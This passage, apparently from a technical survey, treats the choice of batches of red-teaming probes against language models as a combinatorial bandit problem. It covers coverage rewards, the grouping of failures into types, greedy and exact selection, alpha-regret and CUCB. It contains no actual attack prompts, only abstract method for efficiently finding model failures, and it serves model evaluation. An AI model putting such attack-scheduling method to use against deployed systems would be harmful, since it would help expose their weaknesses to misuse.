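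The evaluator can remove this source of dependence by keeping a separate probability for each combination of request and attack setting. The share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds is then a coverage reward, with requests in place of failure types. But this takes many runs. Maple and his co-authors used 3,600 runs per target to try 36 settings on 100 requests, with only one verdict per combination.

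Dependence can also come from conditions that all probes in a round share, such as a filter that the operator turns on and off. Separate probabilities don't help with this. In *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) allow outcomes within a round to depend on each other, but they assume that the expected reward is a function of the average outcomes alone. For coverage, the averages determine the expected reward only if the form of dependence is known. Merlis and Mannor warn that the formula's value can differ from the true expected reward when outcomes are correlated.

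An algorithm that maximizes the formula could therefore have no regret as measured by the formula and still choose a poor batch. For probes A, B and C above, the formula gives the pair A and B a value of 0.75 and the pair A and C a value of 0.7. The evaluator would keep running A and B and lose 0.2 per round.

Per-probe feedback makes this mistake easy to detect. Over 100 rounds of A and B, the formula predicts at least one failure in about 75 rounds, but the evaluator would see about 50. The evaluator should compare predictions with results for whole batches, because checking pairs of probes can miss the problem. Suppose in every round either none of three probes exposes a failure or exactly two do, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. Each probe then has $p = 0.5$ and every pair is independent, but the three together expose at least one failure in 75% of rounds, while the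 formula predicts 87.5%.

### When averages are not enough

The other rewards depend only on failure probabilities, but the expected worst severity depends on the full distribution of each probe's severities. Suppose probe D's responses always have severity 0.5, while probe E's have severity 1 in 45% of runs and are otherwise harmless. D has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45, and is the better choice for a batch of one. But if the batch already contains another probe like D, adding D gains nothing, while adding E raises the expected worst severity by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. *On the Sublinear Regret of Continuous K-Max Bandits* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that which of two options is more valuable can change with the rest of the batch.

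Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit with General Reward Functions*, therefore estimate distributions instead of averages. For every severity level $x$, their algorithm records the share of a probe's runs with severity $x$ or less. It then lowers these shares by a margin for uncertainty, which moves some probability to the highest severity and makes little-tested probes look more promising.

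Estimating a whole distribution doesn't take far more runs than estimating a single average. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error at all severity levels at once, and its margin is the same size as Hoeffding's margin for one failure rate, about 0.14 after 100 runs.

The algorithm's worst-case regret bound grows as $\sqrt{KLT \ln T}$, which matches the rate for the additive count up to a logarithmic factor. The proof requires independent probes, and the constant is so large that, for 30 probes in batches of ten, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 46 million rounds.

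Many judges use only a few severity levels, which makes the problem simpler. The scoring method that Nguyen and colleagues describe gives refusals a zero and combines two ratings from 1 to 5 for everything else, so only nine scores are possible. If the levels are $v_1 < v_2 < \dots$ and $v_0 = 0$, the expected worst severity for independent probes is

$$\sum_l (v_l - v_{l-1}) \left(1 - \prod_{j \in A} \bigl(1 - \Pr[X_j \ge v_l]\bigr)\right).$$

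This is a coverage reward in which each "type" is a severity threshold, weighted by its distance from the threshold below. In the library, the reward equals half the chance of at least one failure plus half the chance of exposing type 2. For P2 and P3, that is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.925, as in the table. The evaluator can therefore estimate how often each probe reaches each threshold and treat the problem as coverage. The reward is submodular because it is a coverage reward.

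The algorithm in *Combinatorial Bandits for Maximum Value Reward Function under Max Value-Index Feedback* (Wang, Chen and Vojnović, 2023) also tracks the probability of each outcome level separately. It works even when the evaluator sees only the worst severity in the batch and which probe caused it.

Averages can also mislead when a probe is a generator of prompts rather than a single prompt. Suppose every prompt from one generator causes a failure 1% of the time, while 1% of the prompts from another always cause a failure and the rest never do. Running 100 new prompts once each gives a 63% chance of at least one failure with either generator. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the aggregate risk, and the highest failure probability among the prompts the worst-query risk. The worst-query risk is always 0.01 for the first generator,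 but has a 63% chance of being 1 for the second. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the general formula. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. An evaluator who wants an attack that works reliably needs to know the distribution of failure probabilities as well as their average.

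### Which failures count as the same

Coverage also depends on how the evaluator groups failures into types. Suppose the evaluator decides to split type 1, the disclosure of private data, into contact details and medical records. All of P1's disclosures are contact details and all of P4's are medical records. P3 exposes each kind with probability 0.25. P1 and P4 no longer overlap, and they become the best pair. Coarser and finer groupings give other answers:

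| Grouping | Best pair | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are one type | P1, P4 | 0.985 |
| Private data, dangerous instructions | P1, P2 | 1.70 |
| Contact details, medical records, dangerous instructions | P1, P4 | 1.75 |
| Each probe's failures are separate types | P1, P3 | 1.90 |

The coarsest grouping turns coverage into the at-least-one reward, and the finest turns it into the additive count. Splitting private data into two types of weight 1 doubled its total weight, which explains part of the change in the third row. If each type has weight 0.5 instead, P1 and P2 are the best pair again, with a coverage of 1.25. The evaluator should therefore decide how much each broad kind of harm matters before splitting it.

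The number of types varies widely in practice. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage over six threat categories. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides behavior into a 25 by 25 grid, which gives 625 possible types; a 5 by 5 grid would give 25. These schemes fix the types in advance, so the evaluator can estimate each $p_{ij}$ from the first round, but someone has to choose the categories or the cell width.

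Using a clustering algorithm to group failures after collecting them also involves choices. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clusters the successful prompts from two versions of a method for composing attacks. It finds 14 groups for one version and 24 for the other, and attributes the difference to the second version's larger number of successes. The additional groups were mostly finer divisions of a similar range of harms. Clustering the first version's tactics instead of its prompts gives nine groups.

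The minimum cluster size in that analysis was 15, so a weakness that had produced only 14 failures could not form its own type. This is a bad property for a coverage reward, since the evaluator may care most about rare failures.

Huang and colleagues argue that types should reflect how a model fails, not what the prompt is about. Clustering prompts by meaning tends to group them by topic, and one topic can contain several unrelated errors. Their system has a language model describe each error, then clusters the failures using both the prompt and the description. These groups are more useful to a developer because failures with a common cause are more likely to have a common fix. But 32% to 51% of failures, depending on the target, fell outside every group, and the evaluator would still have to decide what those are worth.

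Across 12 models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the error rate and the number of clusters. They interpret this as evidence that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. The jump from 14 to 24 groups suggests another explanation, that a clustering algorithm finds more groups when it has more failures. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would help separate the two.

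Clusters can also change as new failures arrive, and then the old estimates of $p_{ij}$ no longer refer to the current types. An evaluator who has stored every response can relabel the responses and recompute the estimates. Alternatively, the evaluator can do without clusters and penalize similarity between probes directly, as determinantal point processes do, but this requires choosing a measure of similarity.

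## Choosing a batch approximately

An evaluator who has settled on a reward still has to find a batch that scores well, and this can be hard even with every failure probability known. At a million batches per second, checking every possible batch is quick for a small library and hopeless for a large one:

| Probes in library | Batch size | Number of batches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 142,506 | 0.14 seconds |
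| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 75 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 billion years |

A better algorithm can skip many of these batches, but probably no algorithm is fast on every library. In the special case where every $p_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, each probe always exposes the same list of types, and the evaluator wants the $K$ lists that together cover the most types. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size) would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which decades of work have found none. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. Since the coverage reward includes this special case, finding its best batch is at least as hard.

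### Greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with an empty batch. At each step, it calculates how much each remaining probe would add to the reward and chooses the one that would add the most, stopping when the batch is full. What a probe adds to coverage depends on the current batch only through $u_i$, the probability that the batch leaves type $i$ unexposed. Every $u_i$ starts at 1, and after choosing probe $j$ the algorithm multiplies each $u_i$ by $1 - p_{ij}$. Choosing ten probes from 1,000 requires 1,000 + 999 + … + 991 = 9,955 calculations of a probe's added reward, which take about a hundredth of a second in total at the speed assumed above.

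On the library of four probes, greedy selection makes a mistake at the first step:

| Probe | Adds to an empty batch | Adds to P3 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| P2 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| P3 | **1.00** | – |
| P4 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

The algorithm picks P3, then P1, for a coverage of 1.45, while P1 and P2 would have given 1.7. Once P3 is in the batch, each specialist adds only half the coverage it would add on its own, and the algorithm never removes a probe.

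How bad can this get? Let $r^*$ be the reward of the best batch, $S$ the batch that greedy selection has built so far, and $g$ the most that any single probe would add to $S$. If the evaluator added the whole of the best batch to $S$, the reward would be at least $r^*$, because extra probes never lower it. By diminishing returns, those $K$ probes together add no more than the sum of what each would add to $S$ separately, which is at most $Kg$. So

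$$r^* - r(S) \le K g.$$

The next greedy choice adds $g$, and therefore closes at least $1/K$ of the remaining shortfall. After $K$ choices the shortfall is at most $(1 - 1/K)^K$ of $r^*$, which leaves

$$r(\text{greedy}) \ge \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^K\right) r^*.$$

A greedy batch is guaranteed at least 75% of the best batch's value for pairs, 67% for batches of five and 65% for batches of ten. The guarantee falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63.2%, as batches get larger. Merlis and Mannor use greedy selection as their example of a selection routine for coverage, and credit the guarantee to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. By the same argument, a greedy batch of 20 is worth at least 88% of the best batch of ten.

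The four-probe library is close to the worst case. If P1 and P2 exposed their types every time, and P3 exposed each type slightly more than half the time, greedy selection would still begin with P3. It would reach a coverage of about 1.5 out of a possible 2, or 75%, which is the minimum the theorem guarantees.

Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that, for maximum coverage, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed share of the best possible coverage above $1 - 1/e$, so no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The proof uses collections of sets in which good and bad choices look alike. Each set contains $1/k$ of the points and belongs to a group of $k$ sets that together cover all the points without overlapping. But $k$ sets from different groups overlap as if drawn at random, and they cover only about $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$ of the points, which approaches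 $1 - 1/e$ as $k$ grows. Feige ties these collections to logical formulas, so that an algorithm with a better guarantee could also recognise which formulas have a solution, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

These are artificial instances, and a real library of probes may be much easier. The evaluator can check this, because the inequality in the greedy proof gives an upper limit on the best reward. For any batch $S$, the best batch is worth at most $r(S)$ plus the $K$ largest additions to $S$. In the library, the empty batch gives a limit of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the batch containing only P3 gives 1 + 0.45 + 0.425 = 1.875. The greedy batch's 1.45 is therefore at least 77% of the best. (The true figure is 85%.)

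One way to improve a greedy batch with little computation is to try swapping each of its probes for each probe outside it. For a batch of ten probes chosen from 1,000, each pass takes 9,900 calculations and can't make the batch worse. In the library, this method replaces P3 with P2 and finds the best pair.

Raising the guarantee itself costs much more. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse a method that tries every possible starting set of $q$ probes, completes each one greedily and keeps the best result. It guarantees a share of at least

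$$1 - \frac{K-q}{K}\left(\frac{K-q-1}{K-q}\right)^{K-q}.$$

| Size of starting set | Guaranteed share for $K = 10$ | Calculations for $L = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain greedy) | 65.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 68.8% | 9 million |
| 2 | 72.5% | 4 billion |

They also prove that, for a fixed batch size, no algorithm can give a higher guarantee with computation of the same order, $L^{q+1}$. Four billion calculations are a lot for a gain of seven percentage points, particularly as the plain greedy batch may already be well above its guarantee.

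The guarantee is higher when the batch contains more than half of the library, because the greedy batch and the best batch must then share some probes. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, prove tighter bounds that depend on this overlap. But few evaluators with a large library can run half of it in every round.

### When to search exactly

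An evaluator choosing batches of five from 30 probes has no reason to settle for a greedy batch. Exact search takes a fraction of a second, which is usually less time than sending the batch to a language model. Even a 75-second search is acceptable if each round ends with several hours of human review.

For larger libraries, *integer programming* can sometimes find the best batch without checking every batch. Each probe gets a variable that is 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if it isn't, and a solver looks for the values that maximise the reward. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) gives formulations of this kind and a *branch-and-bound* algorithm for solving them. Branch and bound splits the possible batches into groups, calculates an upper limit on the reward within each group, and discards any group whose limit is below the best batch found so far. In the library,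 P4 is worth 0.85 on its own and no probe adds more than 0.8 to it, so no pair that includes P4 is worth more than 1.65. An evaluator who has already found P1 and P2, worth 1.7, can discard all three of those pairs. Nemhauser and Wolsey's algorithm calculates its limits with linear programming, which temporarily allows a fraction of a probe in the batch.

The problem is NP-hard, so branch and bound can still take far too long on some libraries. But an evaluator who stops it early keeps the best batch found so far and a limit on how much better any other batch could be.

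Exact search is also the safe choice when the reward lacks the properties that the greedy proof uses. *Joint Sleep Mode Activation and Load Balancing with Dynamic Cell Load* (2026) uses a combinatorial bandit to decide which cells of a mobile network to put to sleep. Adding an element can lower the reward there, so its selection routine evaluates every combination. An example in red-teaming is a reward that counts a type only if two probes in the batch expose it. No single probe is worth anything under this reward, so the first greedy choice is arbitrary. If that choice is P2, the best partner is P3 and the pair is worth 0.4, while P1 and P4 together would be worth 0.765.

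### Regret against α times the best

With a library of 1,000 probes, the evaluator may have to use a routine that never returns the best batch, even with perfect information. Ordinary regret then grows in proportion to $T$, however well the evaluator learns. Theorists therefore lower the benchmark to a level the routine can reach. Xu and Li trace this idea to 2009 work by Kakade and co-authors.

*Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) calls a selection routine *(α, β)-approximate* if, with probability at least β, it returns a batch whose value is at least α times that of the best batch. Greedy selection for coverage has α = $1 - 1/e$ and β = 1. The condition must hold for every set of probabilities the evaluator could supply, because the routine will work from estimates that can take almost any value early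 on.

A β below 1 allows for randomized routines that sometimes fail. The evaluator can raise β by running such a routine several times on the same estimates and keeping the batch with the highest estimated reward. With β = 0.5, five independent runs succeed at least once with probability 0.97.

The *α-regret* over $T$ rounds is

$$\alpha\beta\, T\, r^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(A_t)\right],$$

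where $A_t$ is the batch in round $t$. The benchmark includes β because the definition promises nothing about the batches from failed calls, which could be worthless. The gap of a batch also changes, to $\alpha r^* - r(A)$, and Chen and colleagues count a batch as bad only if this is positive.

α-regret can be a lenient measure, as the small library shows. The best pair covers 1.7 types, so with α = $1 - 1/e$ the benchmark is about 1.07. An evaluator who runs the greedy batch, P3 and P1, for 1,000 rounds has an α-regret of about −375, even though they expose 250 fewer types than they would with the best pair.

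An evaluator can even meet the benchmark without learning anything. Only one of the six pairs, P1 and P4, falls below the benchmark of 1.07. Choosing a pair at random in every round and ignoring the verdicts gives an average coverage of 1.435, so the α-regret is about −360 after 1,000 rounds. Good rounds can also offset bad ones. Running the best pair in 633 rounds and nothing in the other 367 is enough to keep the α-regret below zero.

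*When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which sets the gap to zero in any round that beats the benchmark, so surpluses can't cancel losses. The evaluator who skips 367 rounds has a regret of about 394, and the regret of the one who chooses at random grows in proportion to $T$, by about 15 per 1,000 rounds. But the evaluator who always runs P3 and P1 has zero regret, although a better pair was available in every round.

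A bound on α-regret guarantees a minimum average reward. If the α-regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 50, the evaluator has covered at least 1.02 types per round on average. If the bound grows more slowly than $T$, this minimum rises towards the benchmark. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will ever find the best batch, or do as well as greedy selection would with the true probabilities. In the library, that greedy selection would cover 1.45 types per round on average.

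The evaluator also can't use α-regret to rank routines with different values of α. A routine with α = 0.5 has a benchmark of only 0.85 in the library, so the same sequence of batches has a lower α-regret under this weaker guarantee. The evaluator should instead compare routines by their rewards and, on libraries small enough for exact search, by ordinary regret.

Asking a language model to rank the probes and running its top $K$ is also a selection routine, but one with no known α. The model may choose very good batches in tests, but that doesn't guarantee good batches on all inputs, and without a guarantee the theorems about α-regret don't apply to its choices. The evaluator can restore the guarantee by also computing a greedy batch and running whichever of the two has the higher reward under the current estimates. The result is never worse than greedy on those estimates, so α is again at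 least $1 - 1/e$. However, this rule rejects the model's batch whenever its estimated reward is lower, even if the ranking reflects something useful that the estimates leave out, such as a similarity between an untested probe and a successful one.

### Calling the routine less often

Most combinatorial bandit algorithms call the selection routine in every round because every round changes the estimates. This is practical with greedy selection but slow with an exact search that takes half a minute. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Oh, 2025) shows that the evaluator can keep running the same batch for long stretches with little loss in performance.

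Their adaptive algorithm divides each probe's runs into stages and calls the routine again only when some probe finishes a stage. If a probe's previous stage lasted $n$ runs, its current one ends after

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{TK}{L}\, n}$$

runs. As in the schedule for bandits with only a few updates, these lengths even out the cost of the stages, here to at most about $\sqrt{TK/L}$ each. Each probe goes through only about $\log\log(TK/L)$ stages. Adding up the cost for $L$ probes gives a regret of order $\sqrt{KLT}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for algorithms that call the routine in every round.

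For 30 probes in batches of ten over 1,000 rounds, the first four stages of a probe last 1, 20, 83 and 168 runs. In the 10,000 total runs, the 30 probes can finish at most 127 stages combined, so the evaluator makes no more than about 130 calls. For a million rounds, the limit is only about 165. The number of calls does grow with $\log\log T$, as the paper's abstract states, but the full bound also has a factor of $L$, which matters more for short evaluations.

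This makes exact search practical for more libraries. There are about 30 million batches of ten from 30 probes, so one search takes 30 seconds at a million batches per second. Searching in each of 1,000 rounds would take more than eight hours, while 130 searches take 65 minutes. Kim and colleagues extend their guarantee to nonlinear rewards as long as a higher outcome for a probe never lowers the reward, which is true of coverage. This extension multiplies the regret bound by the maximum possible reward. Because it uses an exact routine, the guarantee bounds ordinary regret, so the evaluator can ignore the problems with α-regret.

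A second algorithm fixes the times of its calls in advance, on much the same schedule as a bandit with few updates. Each time, it finds the most promising batch containing each remaining probe. If even that batch can't plausibly beat the best alternative, the algorithm drops the probe permanently. It then spends the next stage rotating through the batches it has found. The total number of calls is again of order $L \log\log T$, but the calls at each stage don't depend on each other, so several computers can make them at once. The evaluator has to wait for results only about $\log\log T$ times, but the regret bound rises by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, to $K\sqrt{LT}$.

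Kim and colleagues tested both algorithms on synthetic data with 20 arms, batches of three, and an additive reward. Both ran faster than an algorithm that calls the routine in every round, and the fixed-schedule algorithm was the fastest. The every-round algorithm had the lowest regret, the adaptive algorithm's was slightly higher, and the fixed-schedule algorithm's was the highest. There were only 1,140 possible batches, so the test provides little evidence about libraries in which selection is a serious obstacle.

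Kim and colleagues prove that the adaptive algorithm's α-regret with an approximate routine has the same rate as its ordinary regret with an exact one. Xu and Li had earlier proved a bound of order $K\sqrt{LT}$, up to logarithms, with about $L \log T$ calls to the routine. But both proofs assume an additive reward, and if the only limit on a batch is its size, sorting the probes finds the best batch for such a reward without an approximate routine. The results help when other rules make selection hard, for example if some pairs of probes can't run together. They don't cover greedy selection with a coverage reward, which an evaluator with a thousand probes is most likely to use.

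## Optimistic estimates with an approximate selection routine

A selection routine needs a probability for every probe and failure type, but the evaluator has only estimates. If the evaluator gives the routine the raw failure rates, an unlucky start can rule out a good probe for the rest of the evaluation. The standard remedy is to use *upper confidence bounds*, which are estimates raised by a margin for uncertainty so that they probably exceed the true values. A probe with few runs has a wide margin, so it looks promising until the evaluator has tested it more. Wei Chen, Yajun Wang and Yang Yuan published this method in 2013 as CUCB, short for combinatorial upper confidence bound. Chen and colleagues then extended it in the paper that defines (α, β)-approximate routines.

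### One round of CUCB

In round $t$, the evaluator does the following:

1. For each probe $j$, look up the number of runs so far, $N_j$, and the share of those runs that exposed each type $i$, $\hat p_{ij}$.
2. Add a margin to each share and cap the result at 1:

$$U_{ij} = \min\left\{1,\; \hat p_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{3 \ln t}{2 N_j}}\right\}.$$

3. Pass the raised estimates $U_{ij}$ to the selection routine.
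4. Run the batch that the routine returns, and update the counts and shares.

A probe with no runs gets $U_{ij} = 1$ for every type. The $\ln t$ term slowly widens a neglected probe's margin, so the evaluator should eventually come back to it. *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) gives CUCB with the same margin and cap.

Suppose an evaluator with the four-probe library has reached round 1,000, after 1,998 runs, and the observed rates happen to equal the true ones:

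| Probe | Runs | Margin | Raised estimate, type 1 | Raised estimate, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 600 | 0.131 | 1 | 0.131 |
| P2 | 900 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.907 |
| P3 | 98 | 0.325 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| P4 | 400 | 0.161 | 1 | 0.161 |

With only six pairs, the evaluator can search exactly. Under the raised estimates, P2 and P4 have a coverage of 1.922, and P1 and P2 have 1.919, so the search picks P2 and P4. Their true coverage is 1.65, which is 0.05 below the best. P1 and P4 have equal estimates for type 1 because both have reached the cap. Neither probe ever exposes type 2, but P4 has a higher estimate for it only because its margin is wider, and so the search chooses P4 over P1.

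The evaluator runs P2 and P4, which raises their counts by one and shrinks their margins a little. If the observed rates stay the same, the search will choose this pair for 77 rounds in all, until P4's estimate for type 1 has dropped just below the cap, and then return to P1. Over those rounds, the evaluator finds about four fewer types than it would have found by staying with P1.

Greedy selection would have started with P3, whose raised estimates have the highest total, and then added P4. That pair's coverage is 1.853 under the raised estimates, but its true coverage is 1.425.

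### Why raising the estimates works

Write $r(A; p)$ for the reward of batch $A$ under the true probabilities and $r(A; U)$ for its reward under the raised estimates. Let $A^*$ be the truly best batch and $A_t$ the batch that the routine returns. The guarantee for CUCB rests on two inequalities:

$$\alpha\, r(A^*; p) \;\le\; \alpha\, r(A^*; U) \;\le\; r(A_t; U).$$

The left inequality holds if every raised estimate is at least the true probability and the reward is monotone in the probabilities, meaning that raising a probability never lowers the reward. (Earlier, "monotone" meant that adding a probe never lowers the reward. Coverage has both properties.) The right inequality holds because the routine's batch is worth at least α times the best batch under $U$, and that best batch is worth at least as much under $U$ as $A^*$ is.

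Subtracting the true reward of $A_t$ gives a limit on the α-regret of the round:

$$\alpha\, r(A^*; p) - r(A_t; p) \;\le\; r(A_t; U) - r(A_t; p).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the best batch, which the evaluator doesn't know. It contains only the amount by which the raised estimates overvalue the batch that the evaluator has just run. If this amount is small, the batch was nearly as good as the benchmark. If it is large, the evaluator has collected new verdicts on the probes whose estimates are too high, and these verdicts correct the overestimates. The evaluator can therefore be sure of progress without identifying the best batch.

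In the worked round, exact search has α = 1 and the chain is 1.700 ≤ 1.919 ≤ 1.922. The regret is at most 1.922 − 1.650 = 0.272, and is actually 0.05. For greedy selection with α = $1 - 1/e$, the chain is 1.07 ≤ 1.21 ≤ 1.85. The α-regret is at most 0.43, and is actually −0.35 because the greedy pair has a higher value than the benchmark.

The argument doesn't use submodularity, so as long as the evaluator searches exactly, CUCB also works with the reward that counts a type only if two probes expose it, because that reward is monotone in the probabilities.

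The raised estimates can be too low. For one estimate and one fixed number of runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than the margin to at most $2/t^3$. Allowing for any number of runs up to $t$ raises this limit to $2/t^2$, and covering all $m$ estimates raises it to $2m/t^2$. The library has eight estimates, so in round 1,000 the chance that any of them is off by more than its margin is at most 16 in a million. Over any number of rounds, the expected number with such an error is at most $m\pi^2/3$, or about 26, so the expected total loss from these rounds stays below a constant.

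If the routine can fail, the proof needs one more step, because the right inequality is not guaranteed in rounds where it fails. On average, the routine fails in at most a share $1 - \beta$ of rounds, so the loss from failures over $T$ rounds is at most $(1-\beta)\,\alpha\, T\, r^*$. The benchmark $\alpha\beta\, T\, r^*$ is lower than $\alpha\, T\, r^*$ by exactly this amount, which cancels the loss if no reward is negative. In the library, a routine with the same α as greedy selection but β = 0.9 would fail in about 100 of 1,000 rounds and lose at most 107 types, and the factor β lowers the benchmark by 107.

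### Rewards that are not monotone, and estimates that are too low

If a higher probability can lower the reward, raising an estimate can make a good probe look worse. Suppose an evaluator comparing two versions of a model looks for the probe with the least predictable verdict. The evaluator runs one probe per round, and the reward is $p(1-p)$. Probe X has $p = 0.5$ and a reward of 0.25, while probe Y has $p = 0.1$ and a reward of 0.09.

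After 10 runs of X and 200 of Y, the raised estimate for X is 1, so X appears to be worth 0. The raised estimate for Y is about 0.30, so Y appears to be worth 0.21. The evaluator therefore runs Y, which makes the estimate for Y more accurate but not the one for X. Because X's margin can only widen, the evaluator never runs X again and loses 0.16 in every round.

*Joint Sleep Mode Activation and Load Balancing with Dynamic Cell Load* runs CUCB on a reward of this kind, because switching off one cell of a mobile network can overload its neighbours. In simulations, the method outperformed both a reinforcement-learning method and leaving every cell on. But according to the paper, the usual regret guarantees may not hold, and there is no known method with a proof for this setting. Later bounds for CUCB, in *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered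 Arms* (2017), also assume a monotone reward.

The evaluator could repair the argument by scoring each batch with the highest reward it could have under any probabilities within the margins. X would then score 0.25 and Y 0.21, so the evaluator would run X. But the routine would have to find a nearly best batch under these scores, which may be harder than the original problem.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the evaluator may stop running an underestimated probe and never discover the mistake. The left inequality requires high enough estimates only for the probes in the best batch, but the evaluator doesn't know which probes those are, so the evaluator has to raise the estimates for all probes.

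### Regret when rewards add up

How much regret does this argument allow in total? The clearest answer is for the additive count with an exact routine. For this case Kveton and colleagues analysed essentially the same algorithm, which Gai and co-authors had proposed in 2012. If every batch other than the best has the same gap Δ, they prove that the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{267\, K L}{\Delta} \ln T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{3} + 1\right) K L.$$

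The earlier bound by Chen and colleagues grew with $K^2$ instead of $K$. To see where the extra factor came from, consider when the evaluator can choose a bad batch. The raised estimates must overvalue it by at least Δ, so twice the sum of its $K$ margins must be at least Δ. At least one margin must then be $\Delta/2K$ or more, which means that its probe has had at most

$$\frac{6 K^2 \ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

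runs. The earlier proof charged the whole loss of the round to one such probe. With $L$ probes, this allows a total loss of order $K^2 L \ln T / \Delta$.

Kveton and colleagues noticed that this is too pessimistic. If all $K$ margins are around $\Delta/2K$, each bad round adds a run to all $K$ probes, so the number of bad rounds is $K$ times smaller. If only one probe is poorly tested, its margin alone has to be about $\Delta/2$, which is possible only for the first $6 \ln T/\Delta^2$ of its runs. Both extremes give a regret of at most about $6KL \ln T/\Delta$. Handling the cases in between raises the constant to 267.

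The same counting works for α-regret with an approximate routine if the reward is additive, because the loss is again at most twice the sum of the margins by the optimism argument. When the reward is coverage, the effect of an error in one estimate depends on the rest of the batch. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers this case too. For fixed gaps, α-regret still grows only as $\ln T$, but their bound grows faster with the size of the problem.

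No algorithm can improve on the rate $KL \ln T/\Delta$ in general. To prove this, Kveton and colleagues split the library into $L/K$ groups of $K$ probes and let the evaluator run only whole groups. All probes in a group get the same verdict. The failure probability is 0.5 in the best group and $0.5 - \Delta/K$ in the others. This is an ordinary bandit problem with $L/K$ arms and rewards multiplied by $K$. Telling a worse group from the best one takes about $K^2 \ln T/(4\Delta^2)$ runs of it, each of which costs Δ. The regret of any algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems must therefore grow at least as fast as

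$$\frac{K(L-K)}{4\Delta} \ln T.$$

In most red-teaming, unlike in this problem, the evaluator can usually combine probes freely. If the only rule is that a batch holds at most $K$ probes, earlier work by Kveton and co-authors gives a bound for additive rewards that is smaller by a factor of $K$. It is not yet known whether the general bound is the best possible when the gaps differ.

The upper and lower bounds match in their rates but are far apart in size. For 30 probes in batches of ten, with Δ = 1, the upper bound allows a regret of about 555,000 after 1,000 rounds, although an evaluator who chose a bad batch every time would lose only 1,000. The lower bound gives about 345, and strictly it applies only in the limit of large $T$. In full, the worst-case bound by Kveton and colleagues is

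$$47 \sqrt{K L T \ln T} + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{3} + 1\right) K L,$$

which comes to about 69,000 for the same library and number of rounds. Ten probes can't lose more than 10,000 failures in 1,000 rounds, and the bound doesn't drop below the largest possible loss until about 75,000 rounds, or 750,000 runs.

Kveton and colleagues also tested the algorithm for 100,000 rounds on a synthetic problem of finding the best path through a grid. Regret grew with the number of items and shrank as the gaps widened, as the bound predicts. This supports the form of the bound but not its constants. An evaluator with a thousand rounds can conclude from these theorems that the method will eventually work, but needs another source for an estimate of how well it will do by the end of the budget.

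### Margins at realistic budgets

The margins themselves are a more practical concern, because the algorithm uses them in every round. In round 1,000, the margin is $3.22/\sqrt{N_j}$, so a margin of 0.1 takes about 1,036 runs of a single probe:

| Runs of the probe | Margin in round 1,000 | Raised estimate is 1 if the observed rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
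| 100 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 333 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,036 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Getting all 30 probes to a margin of 0.1 would take about 31,000 runs, but 1,000 rounds of ten provide only 10,000. An even split gives each probe 333 runs and a margin of 0.18. With a library of 1,000 probes, an even split gives each probe ten runs, and every raised estimate is then 1. A probe that exposed nothing in ten runs gets the same raised estimate as one that exposed every type in all ten.

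The cap causes a problem with coverage. An untested probe has a raised estimate of 1 for every type, so any batch that contains it appears to cover everything. Once greedy selection picks one such probe, no other probe adds to the estimated coverage, and how the program breaks ties determines the other nine probes in a batch of ten. If it takes probes in list order, it could choose the same nine every round, whatever their verdicts.

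The guarantee holds for any way of breaking ties, so the evaluator can choose a sensible one. Filling the tied places with the least-tested probes would speed up the early rounds, while filling them greedily by observed rates would make better use of verdicts hidden by the cap. Kveton and colleagues avoid the problem at the start by giving every untested probe a value of 1 and every tested one a value of 0 until each has had at least one run. For 30 probes in batches of ten, this takes three rounds with an additive reward but could take up to 30 with coverage, because one untested probe again appears to cover everything.

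### Smaller margins

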